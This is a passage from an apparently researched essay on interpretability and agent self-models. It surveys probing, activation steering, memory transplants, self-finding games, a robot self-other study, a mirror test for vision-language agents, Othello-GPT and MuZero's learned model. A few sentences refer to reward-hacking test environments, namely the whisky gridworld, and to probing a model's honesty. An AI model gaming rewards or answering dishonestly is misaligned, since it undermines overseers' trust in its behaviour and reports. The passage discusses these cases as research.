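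With a larger set of 54 shared features, the figure reached 27 percent. The model always gave a valid answer, so the removals hadn't simply broken it.

The probe direction as a whole affected behaviour much more than random features did, which is a more positive result than the paper's title suggests. But the study shows that the probe's weights alone aren't enough to identify the parts a model uses. It also shows why an effect needs interpretation. In one test of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the features influenced the answers. Removing them didn't make the model honest, though, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent.

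### Interventions in games and robots

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) is closer to the case of an agent's position. Zhang probed two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that predict what will happen next in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Both are simulators that an agent can train in, not policies. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, so the paddle's position is the nearest thing to the position of the player's own body.

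Linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. Probes on raw pixels or a random network's activations did worse than predicting the average, so the trained networks made this information easier to read. Probes for the paddle were almost perfect on both trained networks, but this isn't evidence that training helped, because a probe on raw pixels also reached 0.9989. The paddle is the variable that looks most like a self-state, and without the raw-pixel baseline it would have seemed to be the best evidence of learning.

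Zhang then pushed IRIS's activations along each probe's direction:

h′ = h + αŵ,

where ŵ is the direction and α is the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the network's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. At the largest push, the paddle direction had about 16 times as much effect as the ball directions. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. The evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest, because pushing activations further in almost any direction will tend to change the output more. Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. A more convincing test would check whether the predicted image shows the paddle further to the right when the push is meant to move it there.

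In a robot policy called π0.5, a push had no useful effect. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* that a linear probe could estimate how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95. They then changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there, while the images still showed the robot handling the pear. The probe's estimate hardly changed, so it probably depended on the images and not on the instruction. A second probe, trained on changed instructions as well, did respond to them, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33.

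When Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the first layer's activations towards more progress, probes on later layers still gave the old estimate, and the robot's actions didn't become those of a later stage. They conclude that one can read task progress from the activations but can't use it to steer the robot. However, they pushed along the direction of a first-layer probe, not that of the probe that responded to instructions, so the policy might still use a different code for progress elsewhere.

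Networks can also compensate for damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in which later parts partly make up for a disabled component, so the effect of disabling it understates what it normally does. The paper's zebra finch example shows the opposite error. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion of the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits, so its immediate effect exaggerated the region's own role.

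### Navigation without sight

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), the most informative older study of an agent's memory, combined several of these methods. The researchers trained blind agents to reach a goal in digital copies of real houses. At each step the agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start. Position was an input, so probing for it would have been uninteresting. The researchers wanted to know whether the agents remembered the layout of the house.

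The agents reached the goal 95.1 percent of the time in houses they had never been in, often by following walls. With no memory beyond the current observation, they almost always failed. Their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or some 89 metres of travel. Shortening the memory directly tests whether the agents use it, and the results show that they relied on a long history, but not which facts from it they needed.

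One of those facts may have been whether the agent had just hit something. It had no collision sensor, but it could detect when a forward step moved it less than expected. A linear probe on its memory identified collisions with 98 percent accuracy, and a probe on 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96 percent. Wijmans and colleagues compare these results with 50 percent for random guessing, although always giving the more common answer might do better.

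After one agent had found its way from the start to the goal, the researchers gave its final memory to a second agent, which began at the same start. The second agent had the same architecture, but they had trained it separately to navigate with such memories. Its path efficiency was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first agent, on a scale where 100 means always taking the shortest route. It cut out detours that the first agent had made, and did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

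As controls, some second agents began with an empty memory, and others with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. Agents did no better with the untrained memory than with the empty one, and the trained memory beat both by 13 points. This 13-point gap is a fairer measure of what the transplant contributed than the 22-point gap between the first and second agents. The explanation that worked for the random layer doesn't work here, because passing a route through random weights didn't help.

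The transplant goes further than an ordinary probe because the agent reading the memory has to act. Still, that agent had learned to read the memory, so its success shows that the memory contained usable information about the house. It doesn't establish that the first agent used this information, though the experiment with shorter memories makes that plausible. The researchers also trained a decoder to draw the floor plan from the memory. Its drawings overlapped the true plan by 32.5 percent on average, compared with 12.5 percent for drawings made from an untrained agent's memory.

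### If recoverability is all that representation means

So far, a decodable fact has counted as less than a used one. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, reject this ranking. They define representation by what a readout can recover. If π is a procedure that turns a pattern of activity h into a signal s, then

h represents s if and only if s = π(h).

They mainly argue against the view that a pattern represents whatever caused it, because that view has trouble explaining mistakes. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the rope caused the activity in their visual system, but it seems wrong to say that the activity represented a rope. On the readout definition, it represented a snake, which was a misrepresentation because the object was a rope. Similarly, a decoder trained on a person's waking brain activity may output "dog" while the person is dreaming and there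 is no dog to cause the activity.

Onoo and colleagues support the definition with experiments on image and language networks. They added noise to the activations for an image and then searched for an input that would produce the noisy activations. In the lower and middle layers of some networks, the search recovered the original image almost perfectly even when they added a lot of noise, so many different activation patterns can stand for the same image. The range of these patterns was larger for images that a network classified correctly than for those it got wrong, and it was zero for pure noise. Recoverability therefore seems to reflect something about what a network has learned.

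The definition's consequences depend on who does the reading. In the rope example, π is the person's own report, which is close to what others mean by use. In the dream example, π can be a researcher's decoder. If a researcher's decoder is enough, the random layer with 225 codes represents the agent's position, and so does any untrained network that keeps positions distinct. A defender of the definition can accept this and treat learning and use as further questions. But then we learn very little about an agent from finding that it represents its position, and the finding would be a weak basis for saying that it has a model of itself.

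In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". They distinguish representation as information, as usable information and as information in use, and argue that each serves a different kind of research. An engineer building a brain-computer interface needs signals that a device can read, whether or not the brain uses them. Someone explaining how an animal finds food needs to know which signals guide its behaviour. Restricting representation to information in use would also exclude some things worth studying. For example, a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound can't act on its meaning yet, but the memory may become useful once they learn the language.

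Their review makes much of the dispute seem to be about word choice, and I think that is right as far as it goes. Immertreu and colleagues are not mistaken in calling the NetHack agents' decodable positions representations. The problem arises when someone switches meanings, by showing that a probe can read the position and then explaining the agent's behaviour by what it "knows" about where it is.

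### Why failure shows less than success

One successful probe, with suitable baselines, is enough to show that probes of that kind can decode a fact from the agent's activations. A failed probe doesn't show that the fact is absent, because that would require ruling out every possible decoding method, and the failure rules out only one kind.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice exam questions. A linear probe was right only 31.85 percent of the time. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give the activations at different points in the text, was right 87.98 percent of the time. With random labels, the attention probe reached only 28.24 percent, so its success wasn't just due to an ability to fit anything. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe could easily have concluded that the activations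 didn't contain the answer. Similarly, in one layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while a probe with hidden layers reached 0.91.

A more powerful probe doesn't always help, because it may compute some of the information itself. In the maze, a sufficiently complex probe could reconstruct the agent's position from a stored list of its past moves, even if the network had never calculated that position.

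Su and Zhang add that the sample may be too small. They looked for signs of a drone's motion in networks that classify video of its flight. When their probes combined several features, the highest correlation between predicted and actual motion was 0.080 on data the probes hadn't trained on. They calculate that an experiment of that size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or higher. Their result therefore doesn't show that the networks ignored motion or lacked information about it.

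Examining what goes into the network is sometimes a better way to show that information is absent, and it doesn't require a probe. If the maze agent's memory resets between episodes and its weights stay fixed, its activations can't carry information about which way it turned in the previous episode unless something in the new episode depends on that turn. This argument doesn't work for a fact that the agent could have inferred from its observations, and the blind agents' knowledge of collisions shows how indirect such an inference can be.

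### What proven use leaves open

Suppose the evidence for the maze agent were as strong as possible. When an experimenter replaces the code for row 2 with the code for row 8, the agent makes the turn it would make at row 8. Random changes of the same size don't have this effect, and the result holds for many pairs of rows. The agent's position would then be part of its working state, the information it uses to choose its moves.

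It would still be unclear exactly what the code represented. Baker and colleagues discuss a well-known example, a region of the frog's brain that responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the frog's attempt to catch them. Researchers have known for decades that this region plays a causal role, but they still debate whether its activity represents food or just small moving objects. The two usually occur together in the frog's normal surroundings, and both descriptions explain why the frog snaps.

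The maze agent's code could likewise mean that the agent is at row 8, that its view comes from row 8, or that it has reached a certain stage of its usual route. An experimenter could test the last possibility by moving the agent to row 8 along an unfamiliar route. But replacing the code can't show whether the agent represents the position as its own, because in a maze with only one character, the agent would make the same moves whether it did or not.

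## Whether agents can tell which body is theirs

In a maze with one character, "the character I control", "the only character" and "the thing that moves" all refer to the same object, so probes for any of them train on identical labels. Adding a second character separates these descriptions, as long as the agent could equally have controlled either one.

Suppose the maze contains a red and a blue character. In each episode the game picks one at random to obey the agent, and the other wanders about. Let s be 1 when the agent controls red and 0 when it controls blue. The column of the agent's own character is then

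x_self = s·x_red + (1 − s)·x_blue.

A network could treat both characters as objects in the scene and store x_red, x_blue and s as separate numbers. A linear probe can weight and add these numbers but can't multiply s by a column, so its best estimate of x_self is halfway between the two characters. If a linear probe does much better than that across all episodes, the network itself has picked out the column of the character it controls. The NetHack probes couldn't have tested this, because the agent was the same character in every room.

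### Finding oneself among several candidates

An agent can work out quickly which character it controls. Suppose it controls one of four identical characters, and the other three each move at random in one of four directions. Each of those three has a one in four chance of moving the way the agent pressed, so after one key press an average of 0.75 of them could still be mistaken for the agent's own character. After three presses the average is about 0.05.

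De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues built video games that pose this problem in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023). Their minimal notion of self is a representation of one's body at a place and time, plus a tag that marks it as the agent taking the actions. A decoded row and column could give the body's location but not the tag. An agent has to infer which body to tag, which they call self-orienting, and they argue that any agent has to keep doing this.

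In self-finding games, players must identify themselves among several candidates to play well. The 124 people tested played nearly optimally. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complex games. A likely reason is that in most games the player's character is the same object every time, so a policy can come to depend on that object without having to find it.

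The comparison is weaker evidence about what machines can learn, because people come to such a game with years of practice at finding cursors and characters on screens, while these algorithms usually start from random weights. Paul, a philosopher and co-author of the 2023 study, calls the task "the avatar problem" in *The computational self* and proposes that people solve it much as they centre on themselves in the real world.

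*Reverse-engineering the centered self* points out that partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of acting on incomplete observations, don't explicitly represent solving a problem from one's own perspective. It adds a step in which the agent settles on a representation of itself and its world before planning. In two sets of "centering games", this model captured features of people's behaviour that the alternatives missed, in particular how hard it is to search through possible ways of representing the problem.

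### Later machines and the same problem

The 2023 results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024), detecting the controlled object was already the first step in learning a game. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Reason to Play*, although they didn't repeat the self-finding games. They gave eight reasoning models (language models that write out their reasoning before they act) text descriptions of small games. The descriptions named the objects only by colour, and the models had to discover the rules by playing.

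In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 received the positions of three objects called DARKBLUE, GREEN and ORANGE, with no hint about which one it controlled. It spent most of its first 12,115 characters of reasoning trying to work this out. It considered what each move would do if it were GREEN or DARKBLUE, then chose "up". DARKBLUE moved from (6, 9) to (6, 8), and the model concluded that DARKBLUE was its character. It then referred to DARKBLUE as "we" and calculated that GREEN was 8 steps away and ORANGE 15.

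The model now planned its moves from DARKBLUE's coordinates, which gave them a different role from those of GREEN and ORANGE. This is very close to attaching a tag. But this was a single run of a game without lookalikes, and one matching move would be poor evidence in a room full of moving objects.

The broader results suggest that the gap between people and machines has closed for this kind of game. Averaged over the games, the median number of steps to a first win on a level was 73 for people, 71 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 4,657 for DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These figures cover everything that goes into learning a game, so they don't separately measure how well a player identifies which body is its own.

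Botos and colleagues also checked the code of a DDQN agent from another 2023 study of these games and found seven errors. One restricted the agent's random exploration to two actions, even in games with six, which would make it hard for the agent to find out what the other controls move. Nothing suggests that De Freitas and colleagues made such a mistake, but "far from optimal" describes how a particular implementation performed, which may not be the best that reinforcement learning can do.

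Sometimes the label for an agent's body comes from outside the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar grid games, doesn't include any explanation of what the objects represent or how an agent's inputs affect them, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes software that analyses such a grid and writes a briefing for the language model. In one game, the briefing labelled a blue and orange square "YOU (80%)" and proposed pressing an arrow key to see whether the square moved by one tile. The model began the level by pressing a single key. This may well have confirmed the label, but the software had supplied both the guess and the test.

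### Control as a sign of ownership

*Marti-5* turns the test with the arrow key into a calculation. Its agent consists of symbol tables rather than a neural network, and it learned to play the Atari games Pong and Breakout. It starts with the 10 percent of its input values that change most actively, and treats each as a possible part of itself. For each candidate it computes

PMI = log₂(P₁ / P₀).

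Here P₀ is the probability of the candidate's new value given only its old value, and P₁ is the probability given the agent's last action as well. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures, in bits, how much the action helps predict the new value. One bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability. If PMI averages at least 1 bit over several thousand steps, the program classifies the candidate as part of the self.

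Suppose the agent's racket in Pong moves up, moves down or stays put equally often. Knowing the action raises the probability of the racket's next position from 1/3 to 1, a gain of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The gain for the opponent's racket is close to zero. The agent then uses the value it has accepted. It picks a desirable next situation, finds where its own racket would be in that situation, and chooses the action most likely to move the racket there.

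This calculation measures control rather than ownership, so a remote-controlled car would pass if it responded to the agent as promptly as the racket does. The agent's own body could fail if the agent always made the same move from the same position. The position alone would then predict the next one, and knowing the action would add nothing. The agent therefore has to vary its actions to find its own body, as DeepSeek V3.2 did when it tried "up" to see what would happen.

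### Matching joint angles to a visible body

A robot can also use the sensed angles of its own joints as evidence. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* describes a humanoid with 29 joints that appears on camera with a person or a second robot. Each robot arm from Lipson's laboratory was alone in view, so the system didn't have to work out which body to model. With the humanoid, a separate program extracts two silhouettes from each frame, and the system has to choose the robot's own without being told which is correct or what the robot looks like.

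The system learns from timing. The joint angles at this moment should fit one of the two silhouettes in the current frame, but probably neither silhouette from another moment. One network turns the joint angles and the robot's heading into a list of numbers f. A second network turns the silhouettes into lists g₁ and g₂. The system then gives silhouette k the weight

α_k = exp(f·g_k / τ) / [exp(f·g₁ / τ) + exp(f·g₂ / τ)].

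The dot product f·g_k scores how well the joint angles match silhouette k. The constant τ is only 0.003, so nearly all the weight goes to the better match. The weighted sum α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ summarizes the frame. Training adjusts both networks until f matches the summary of its own frame better than the summaries of 31 other frames. Choosing the person wouldn't achieve this, because the person's pose doesn't help identify which joint angles go with the frame.

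The researchers trained and tested the system separately on 25,667 real frames with a person and on 9,000 simulated frames with a second robot of the same build. The table shows how often each method chose the right body, in percent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | 99.69 | 99.50 |
| Same system with equal weights | 75.09 | 95.78 |
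| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02 | 48.78 |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90 | 51.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05 | 61.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91 | 59.44 |

The result with two identical robots is more important because a system can't tell them apart by their outlines. When the other body is a person's, a system could recognise the robot by its outline without using the joint angles.

The last four rows are vision-language models, which process both images and text. They received the scene and the joint angles but no training on the task. The study describes their scores as at or only slightly above chance, which doesn't fit LLaVA's 77.02 percent. LLaVA may have picked whichever body looked like a robot, since its score dropped to chance when both bodies looked like robots. The low scores show that these models couldn't do the matching without training, but they don't show whether the models could learn it.

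The humanoid's joint sensors measure only its own joints, like the elbow sensor of Anderson and Perlis's imaginary robot JP-B4, so its system never has to work out whose angles it is reading. The system learns to connect those readings with one of several bodies in a picture.

The system can identify its own body only if the two bodies are in different poses. The researchers paired the two robots' poses at random in the simulated frames. If the second robot copied every movement of the first, both silhouettes would fit the joint angles and the system could not tell which body was its own. The researchers define the self as the visible body that changes in agreement with the robot's internal state, so a perfect mimic would also meet the definition.

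### What happens when the robot confuses itself with another

The silhouettes the system chooses then serve as training data for a body model, which predicts the space the robot's body occupies at given joint angles. The researchers tested how much the model's accuracy depends on correct choices by replacing some of the robot's silhouettes with the other body's. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true silhouettes as a share of the total area that either covered.

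The overlap was 0.902 when all the training silhouettes were correct, and also when the system had chosen the silhouettes itself. It fell to 0.867 when 90 percent were correct, 0.716 at 70 percent, 0.522 at 60 percent and 0.107 at 50 percent. With a few wrong silhouettes, the model predicted the robot's body plus a faint image of the other body, but with many it no longer separated the two.

The choice of body therefore matters within the system. A model trained on the right body also helped the robot act. Using this model, the robot came close enough to switch on a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, and in 10 of 14 tests it found a way to reach the lamp through a round hole in a board.

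### A mirror test for vision-language agents

Psychologists have used mirrors to test animals for self-recognition since 1970, starting with chimpanzees. They still disagree about whether an animal that passes is self-aware or has learned to match its movements to what it sees. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for agents controlled by a vision-language model, and describes what it measures as a functional ability, not self-awareness.

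The agent sees a simulated room from a first-person view that never includes its own body. The room contains coloured cubes and a mirror that is not identified as one. To succeed, the agent has to find out the colour of its body and go to the matching cube. In other versions of the test, the researchers removed the mirror, gave the agent a false statement about its colour, added between one and six other agents, or partly hid the reflection among clutter. In the cluttered room, the agent only had to name its colour at the end. The table gives the success rates of five of the eight models, in percent.

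| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other agents | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91 percent with a mirror, but it also scored 52 percent without one, when it had no way of seeing its colour. Some of its successes must therefore have come from guesses or from other regularities in the task. The mirror still clearly helped it, and it helped Qwen 3.6 Plus even more. All the scores correspond to whole numbers out of 21, so each probably comes from 21 runs, and differences of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance.

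The false statement reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate to 14 percent, even though the mirror came into its view in every run. An agent could also describe itself correctly and still fail. With the false statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at least once in 95 percent of runs but chose the right cube in only 33 percent.

The basic mirror condition has the same weakness as a maze with one character. The only body in the mirror is the agent's, so a system could pass by going to the cube that matches the robot it sees, without recognising that robot as itself. The condition with other agents better tests whether the system marks a reflection as its own. But Ziliotto and colleagues allowed some agents in that condition to share a colour, so an agent that mistook another's reflection for its own could still choose the right cube. A stricter version would give every agent a different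 colour and check whether the system moves to find out which reflection moves with it.

### "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello

A network can also have an internal code that seems to mark something as its own, even when it has no body or player in the game. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in random legal games of Othello, a board game in which black and white take turns placing pieces and capturing each other's. The network received lists of moves and never saw the board, but probes could decode which squares were occupied and by whose pieces.

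At first this took a nonlinear probe, because the researchers were asking whether each piece was black or white. Later work showed that a linear probe was enough if it asked whether a piece was "mine" or "theirs", with "mine" meaning that it belonged to the side about to move. The reason is the same as with the red and blue characters. Let c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece's status as "mine" or "theirs" is then

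m = c·p.

If the activations contain m, finding the colour requires computing c = m·p. A linear probe can't compute this product, so it does little better than guessing over all turns. A colour probe trained only on black's turns would get excellent results there, because m and c are equal on those turns, but it would get every piece wrong on white's turns.

The network uses this code to predict moves. When researchers reversed it for a square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But the code for a black piece switches from "mine" to "theirs" as soon as the turn passes to white, even though the piece stays where it is. The network predicts moves for both sides, and it was trained on random games, so nothing in its training would have led it to favour either.

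"Belongs to the side about to move" describes the code just as well as "mine" and doesn't involve a self. The network could be said to control whichever side is moving, which would make "mine" fit during that side's turn, but this self would change sides dozens of times in a game, and its interests would reverse each time. The word "mine" came from the researchers, and neither the probe's accuracy nor the effect of the intervention shows that the network represents anything as its own.

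A different experiment could separate "the colour I play" from "the colour about to move" by having a network play black in some games and white in others, and also predict its opponent's moves. The two descriptions would then refer to different pieces on the opponent's turn. If a code in the network tracked its own colour throughout the game, and changing that code made the network play for the other side, the label "mine" would be much better justified. The same caution applies to any probe for "the agent's position", since that name also comes from a researcher's labels.

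### A marked body without a model of the policy

An agent marks one body as self if it reliably finds its character among lookalikes, keeps track of it when the game switches the controls, and chooses its moves accordingly. The strongest evidence so far comes from systems whose designers built in the comparison, such as the humanoid and *Marti-5*. For the language models, the evidence is their behaviour and written reasoning, and these studies haven't located a corresponding tag in the activations.

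An agent can identify its own body without a model of its policy. The humanoid's matching system compares joint angles with silhouettes, regardless of what caused the pose. If its engineers replaced the program that decides how the robot moves, the system should still find the right body as long as the poses resembled those in its training data. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that it represents how the robot would act. Similarly, *Marti-5*'s tables record where the racket would go after each action, but don't predict which action the agent would choose in some other position.

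An agent can also identify its body without knowing how it was trained. DeepSeek V3.2 treated a dark blue object as itself throughout a game. It could discover which object moved when it chose "up" without knowing that it is a language model trained by a company.

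## Whether an agent represents its own policy or only has one

An agent can have a policy without representing it, as with the maze agent's habit of turning left. An agent also has a plan if its activations encode "forward, forward, left" before it reaches a junction and this code guides its moves. But a plan isn't a model of the policy, because such a model would have to predict what the agent would do at a junction it isn't at and may never visit.

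A researcher can easily answer that question by feeding the network an observation of the junction and seeing which move comes out. The network contains the answer in this sense, but so does every policy. Whether the agent represents its own policy depends on whether it can get the answer itself and use it as a prediction, instead of simply making the move.

### A door that opens 72 percent of the time

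When the agent stands at a closed door, it tries the door with probability 0.9, and trying succeeds with probability 0.8. The door never opens by itself. Suppose part of the network learns to predict whether the door will be open at the next step, without receiving the agent's action. The right prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general, such a predictor learns

P^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a),

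where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all available actions. The predictor's figure looks like a fact about the door, but it depends just as much on the agent. The policy is folded into the world model.

If further training reduces the agent's rate of trying to 0.5, the probability that the door opens will be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The folded predictor stays at 0.72 until someone retrains it. Even then, if it averages 100 old encounters with 100 new ones, it will fall only to 0.56. A predictor that stores the rate of trying separately from the door's reliability can replace 0.9 with 0.5 and get 0.40 immediately. It can also predict that the door would open with probability 0.8 if the agent always tried.

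The separate policy part still has to detect that the policy has changed. It could count how often the agent tries the door, which doesn't require seeing whether the door opens, or it could get the rate from the current policy itself. The folded predictor can't make this correction, because 0.72 doesn't determine how often the agent tries or how often the door opens when it does. An agent that tries 80 percent of the time at a door that opens on 90 percent of tries would produce the same figure.

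*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives general definitions of three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations from actions, an agent model predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts both together. When the policy is fixed and the agent can see the full state, the joint model reduces to the table of state-to-state transition probabilities given by the formula above. An agent that models its own policy has an agent model of itself.

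### Predictors that know the action

Even if the predictor is told what the agent does, it may not learn to predict 0.8 for trying the door and 0 for walking past. If the agent tried the door every time in training, the predictor could ignore the action and be just as accurate. It might then predict 0.8 even for an agent that walks past. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as prediction of the effects of actions degenerating into prediction of behaviour.

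In one example from Nam and colleagues, a simulated agent has to push a block to a target position. In the expert demonstrations, an agent far from the block usually moves towards it. A world model trained on these demonstrations did badly when the task was to avoid the block, although the positions and movements had each appeared in training. Its predictions also depended less on the action it was given in regions where the demonstrations mostly showed one kind of movement. Nam and colleagues found similar failures in several environments and types of world model. Predictors that received the true state instead of images also got worse, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

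Predictions can also depend on the policy when a predictor takes the action fully into account but lacks something the agent saw. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability 0.5. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The model predicts the reward from the actions alone and has no information about which bear the agent met.

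Suppose the agent has hugged 90 percent of the teddy bears it met and 10 percent of the grizzlies. Nine out of ten recorded hugs then involve a teddy bear, so the model predicts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for going to the forest and hugging. An agent that hugged every bear it met would average only 0.25. If staying at home earns 0.6, an agent that relies on the model would choose the forest, though even hugging only teddy bears averages just 0.5 there.

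The hug had become evidence about which bear the agent had seen, because of how the old policy chose its actions. Rezende and colleagues solve this by also giving the model a variable that carries all the influence of what the agent saw on its action. The corrected model can make predictions for a changed policy, but someone still has to supply that policy.

### What MuZero's model learned

Rezende and colleagues named MuZero as a prominent example of a model that doesn't receive later observations. MuZero is a program from DeepMind that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it has learned. The model turns the current state into a list of numbers z, and then uses two functions:

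(z′, r) = g(z, a) and (p, v) = f(z).

The function g predicts the next list of numbers and the reward if the agent takes action a. The function f gives a probability p for each action and an estimated value v. Training pushes p towards the choices that MuZero's own search makes, and the search can apply f to positions that MuZero has predicted but not reached. MuZero can therefore predict, to a limited extent, what it would do in those positions, because its designers built in that ability.

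The function g takes the action as an input, so in principle it could work for any policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does in two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. The paper compared the rewards that the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the sequences would really earn. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. The paper also used models saved at different stages of training to evaluate the agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. Early models made large errors about later policies in the two control tasks, but much smaller ones in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

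He and colleagues then stopped p from guiding the search, so it tried unlikely actions as readily as likely ones. They also replaced the value estimates with simulated play. The search partly worked in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Their explanation is that p normally keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

MuZero's policy therefore appears in its model in two ways. The output p represents which actions MuZero would choose. The uneven accuracy of g also reflects the policy but doesn't represent it. A model can depend heavily on a policy even if it can't be used to answer any question about that policy, just as a map drawn only along one person's walks doesn't contain a model of the walker.

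*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that MuZero's training objective may fail to recover the correct values even with a perfect model of a random environment. Some of MuZero's errors elsewhere could therefore come from the objective rather than from too narrow a range of experience, although He and colleagues tested MuZero in environments without randomness.

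*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) found that a model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when there was more data. *WoVR+* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares success rates inside a learned world model with those of a real robot, using two policies on each of three tasks and 120 attempts per policy-task pair in each setting. The correlation was 0.97, which is good evidence that the world model preserved broad differences in performance. But with only six pairs, much of the correlation could come from some tasks being harder than others. A model could get those differences right without distinguishing well between policies.

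### What an expected return of 0.6 means

Value estimates raise the same problem as the door. The value of a state under policy π is

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) [r + γV^π(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The policy is in the formula, but it doesn't follow that the agent knows its limits.

Suppose two agents each get one chance at a door, and opening it earns 1 point. The first always tries, but its door jams 40 percent of the time. The second has a door that always opens when tried, but it tries only 60 percent of the time. Both have an expected return of 0.6. Only the second could do better by behaving differently, but it can't learn this from the expected return alone. If an engineer made both agents try every time, their expected returns would be 0.6 and 1.0. A stored average of past returns would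 stay at 0.6 for both until they had new experience. An estimate calculated from how often the agent tries and how often the door opens could be updated immediately, rising to 1.0 for the second agent and staying at 0.6 for the first.

Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the return from the best available actions, even if the agent often does something else, so these estimates don't describe the agent's actual policy. On-policy methods estimate the return from what the agent really does. Here are the two kinds of estimate for the original door, which yields 80 percent of the time:

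| Estimate | Agent tries 90% of the time | Agent tries 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy value, after enough experience | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Value of the best action | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a case where this difference matters. An agent heading for some gold can drink whisky for a small extra reward. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. An off-policy learner may still value the position after drinking as if it would walk straight to the gold. An on-policy learner can learn that drinking leads to poor returns and avoid the whisky.

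The on-policy learner's estimate is better, but it is still an average of what happened after earlier drinks. To predict the trouble before its first drink, the agent would need to represent how it would act afterwards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the whisky environment for agents built on language models, which could read a description of the whisky's effect in advance. If such an agent then refused its first drink because its later moves would be random, the refusal would be much better evidence of a policy model than a low value learned from experience.

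Researchers can predict from a language model's activations whether it will answer a problem correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested linear probes on activations from before the model begins its answer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 to 0.87 for the difficulty of problems to human test-takers, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap. Its best probe reached 0.88 for competition problems with human difficulty ratings, but 0.58 for school problems whose ratings came from language models' attempts.

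Part of the gap may be noise, since a success rate estimated from a few attempts is less exact than a rating based on many people. The results are still a reason for caution, because a probe that predicts a model's failures may be detecting that a problem is hard in general rather than that the model is bad at it. Problems that are easy for people and hard for the model, or the reverse, can help distinguish the two.

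### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence that a trained network can encode its future moves comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that solved 97.3 percent of new puzzles on 8-by-8 boards. Its designers hadn't given it a world model or a search procedure. Its memory had the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers.

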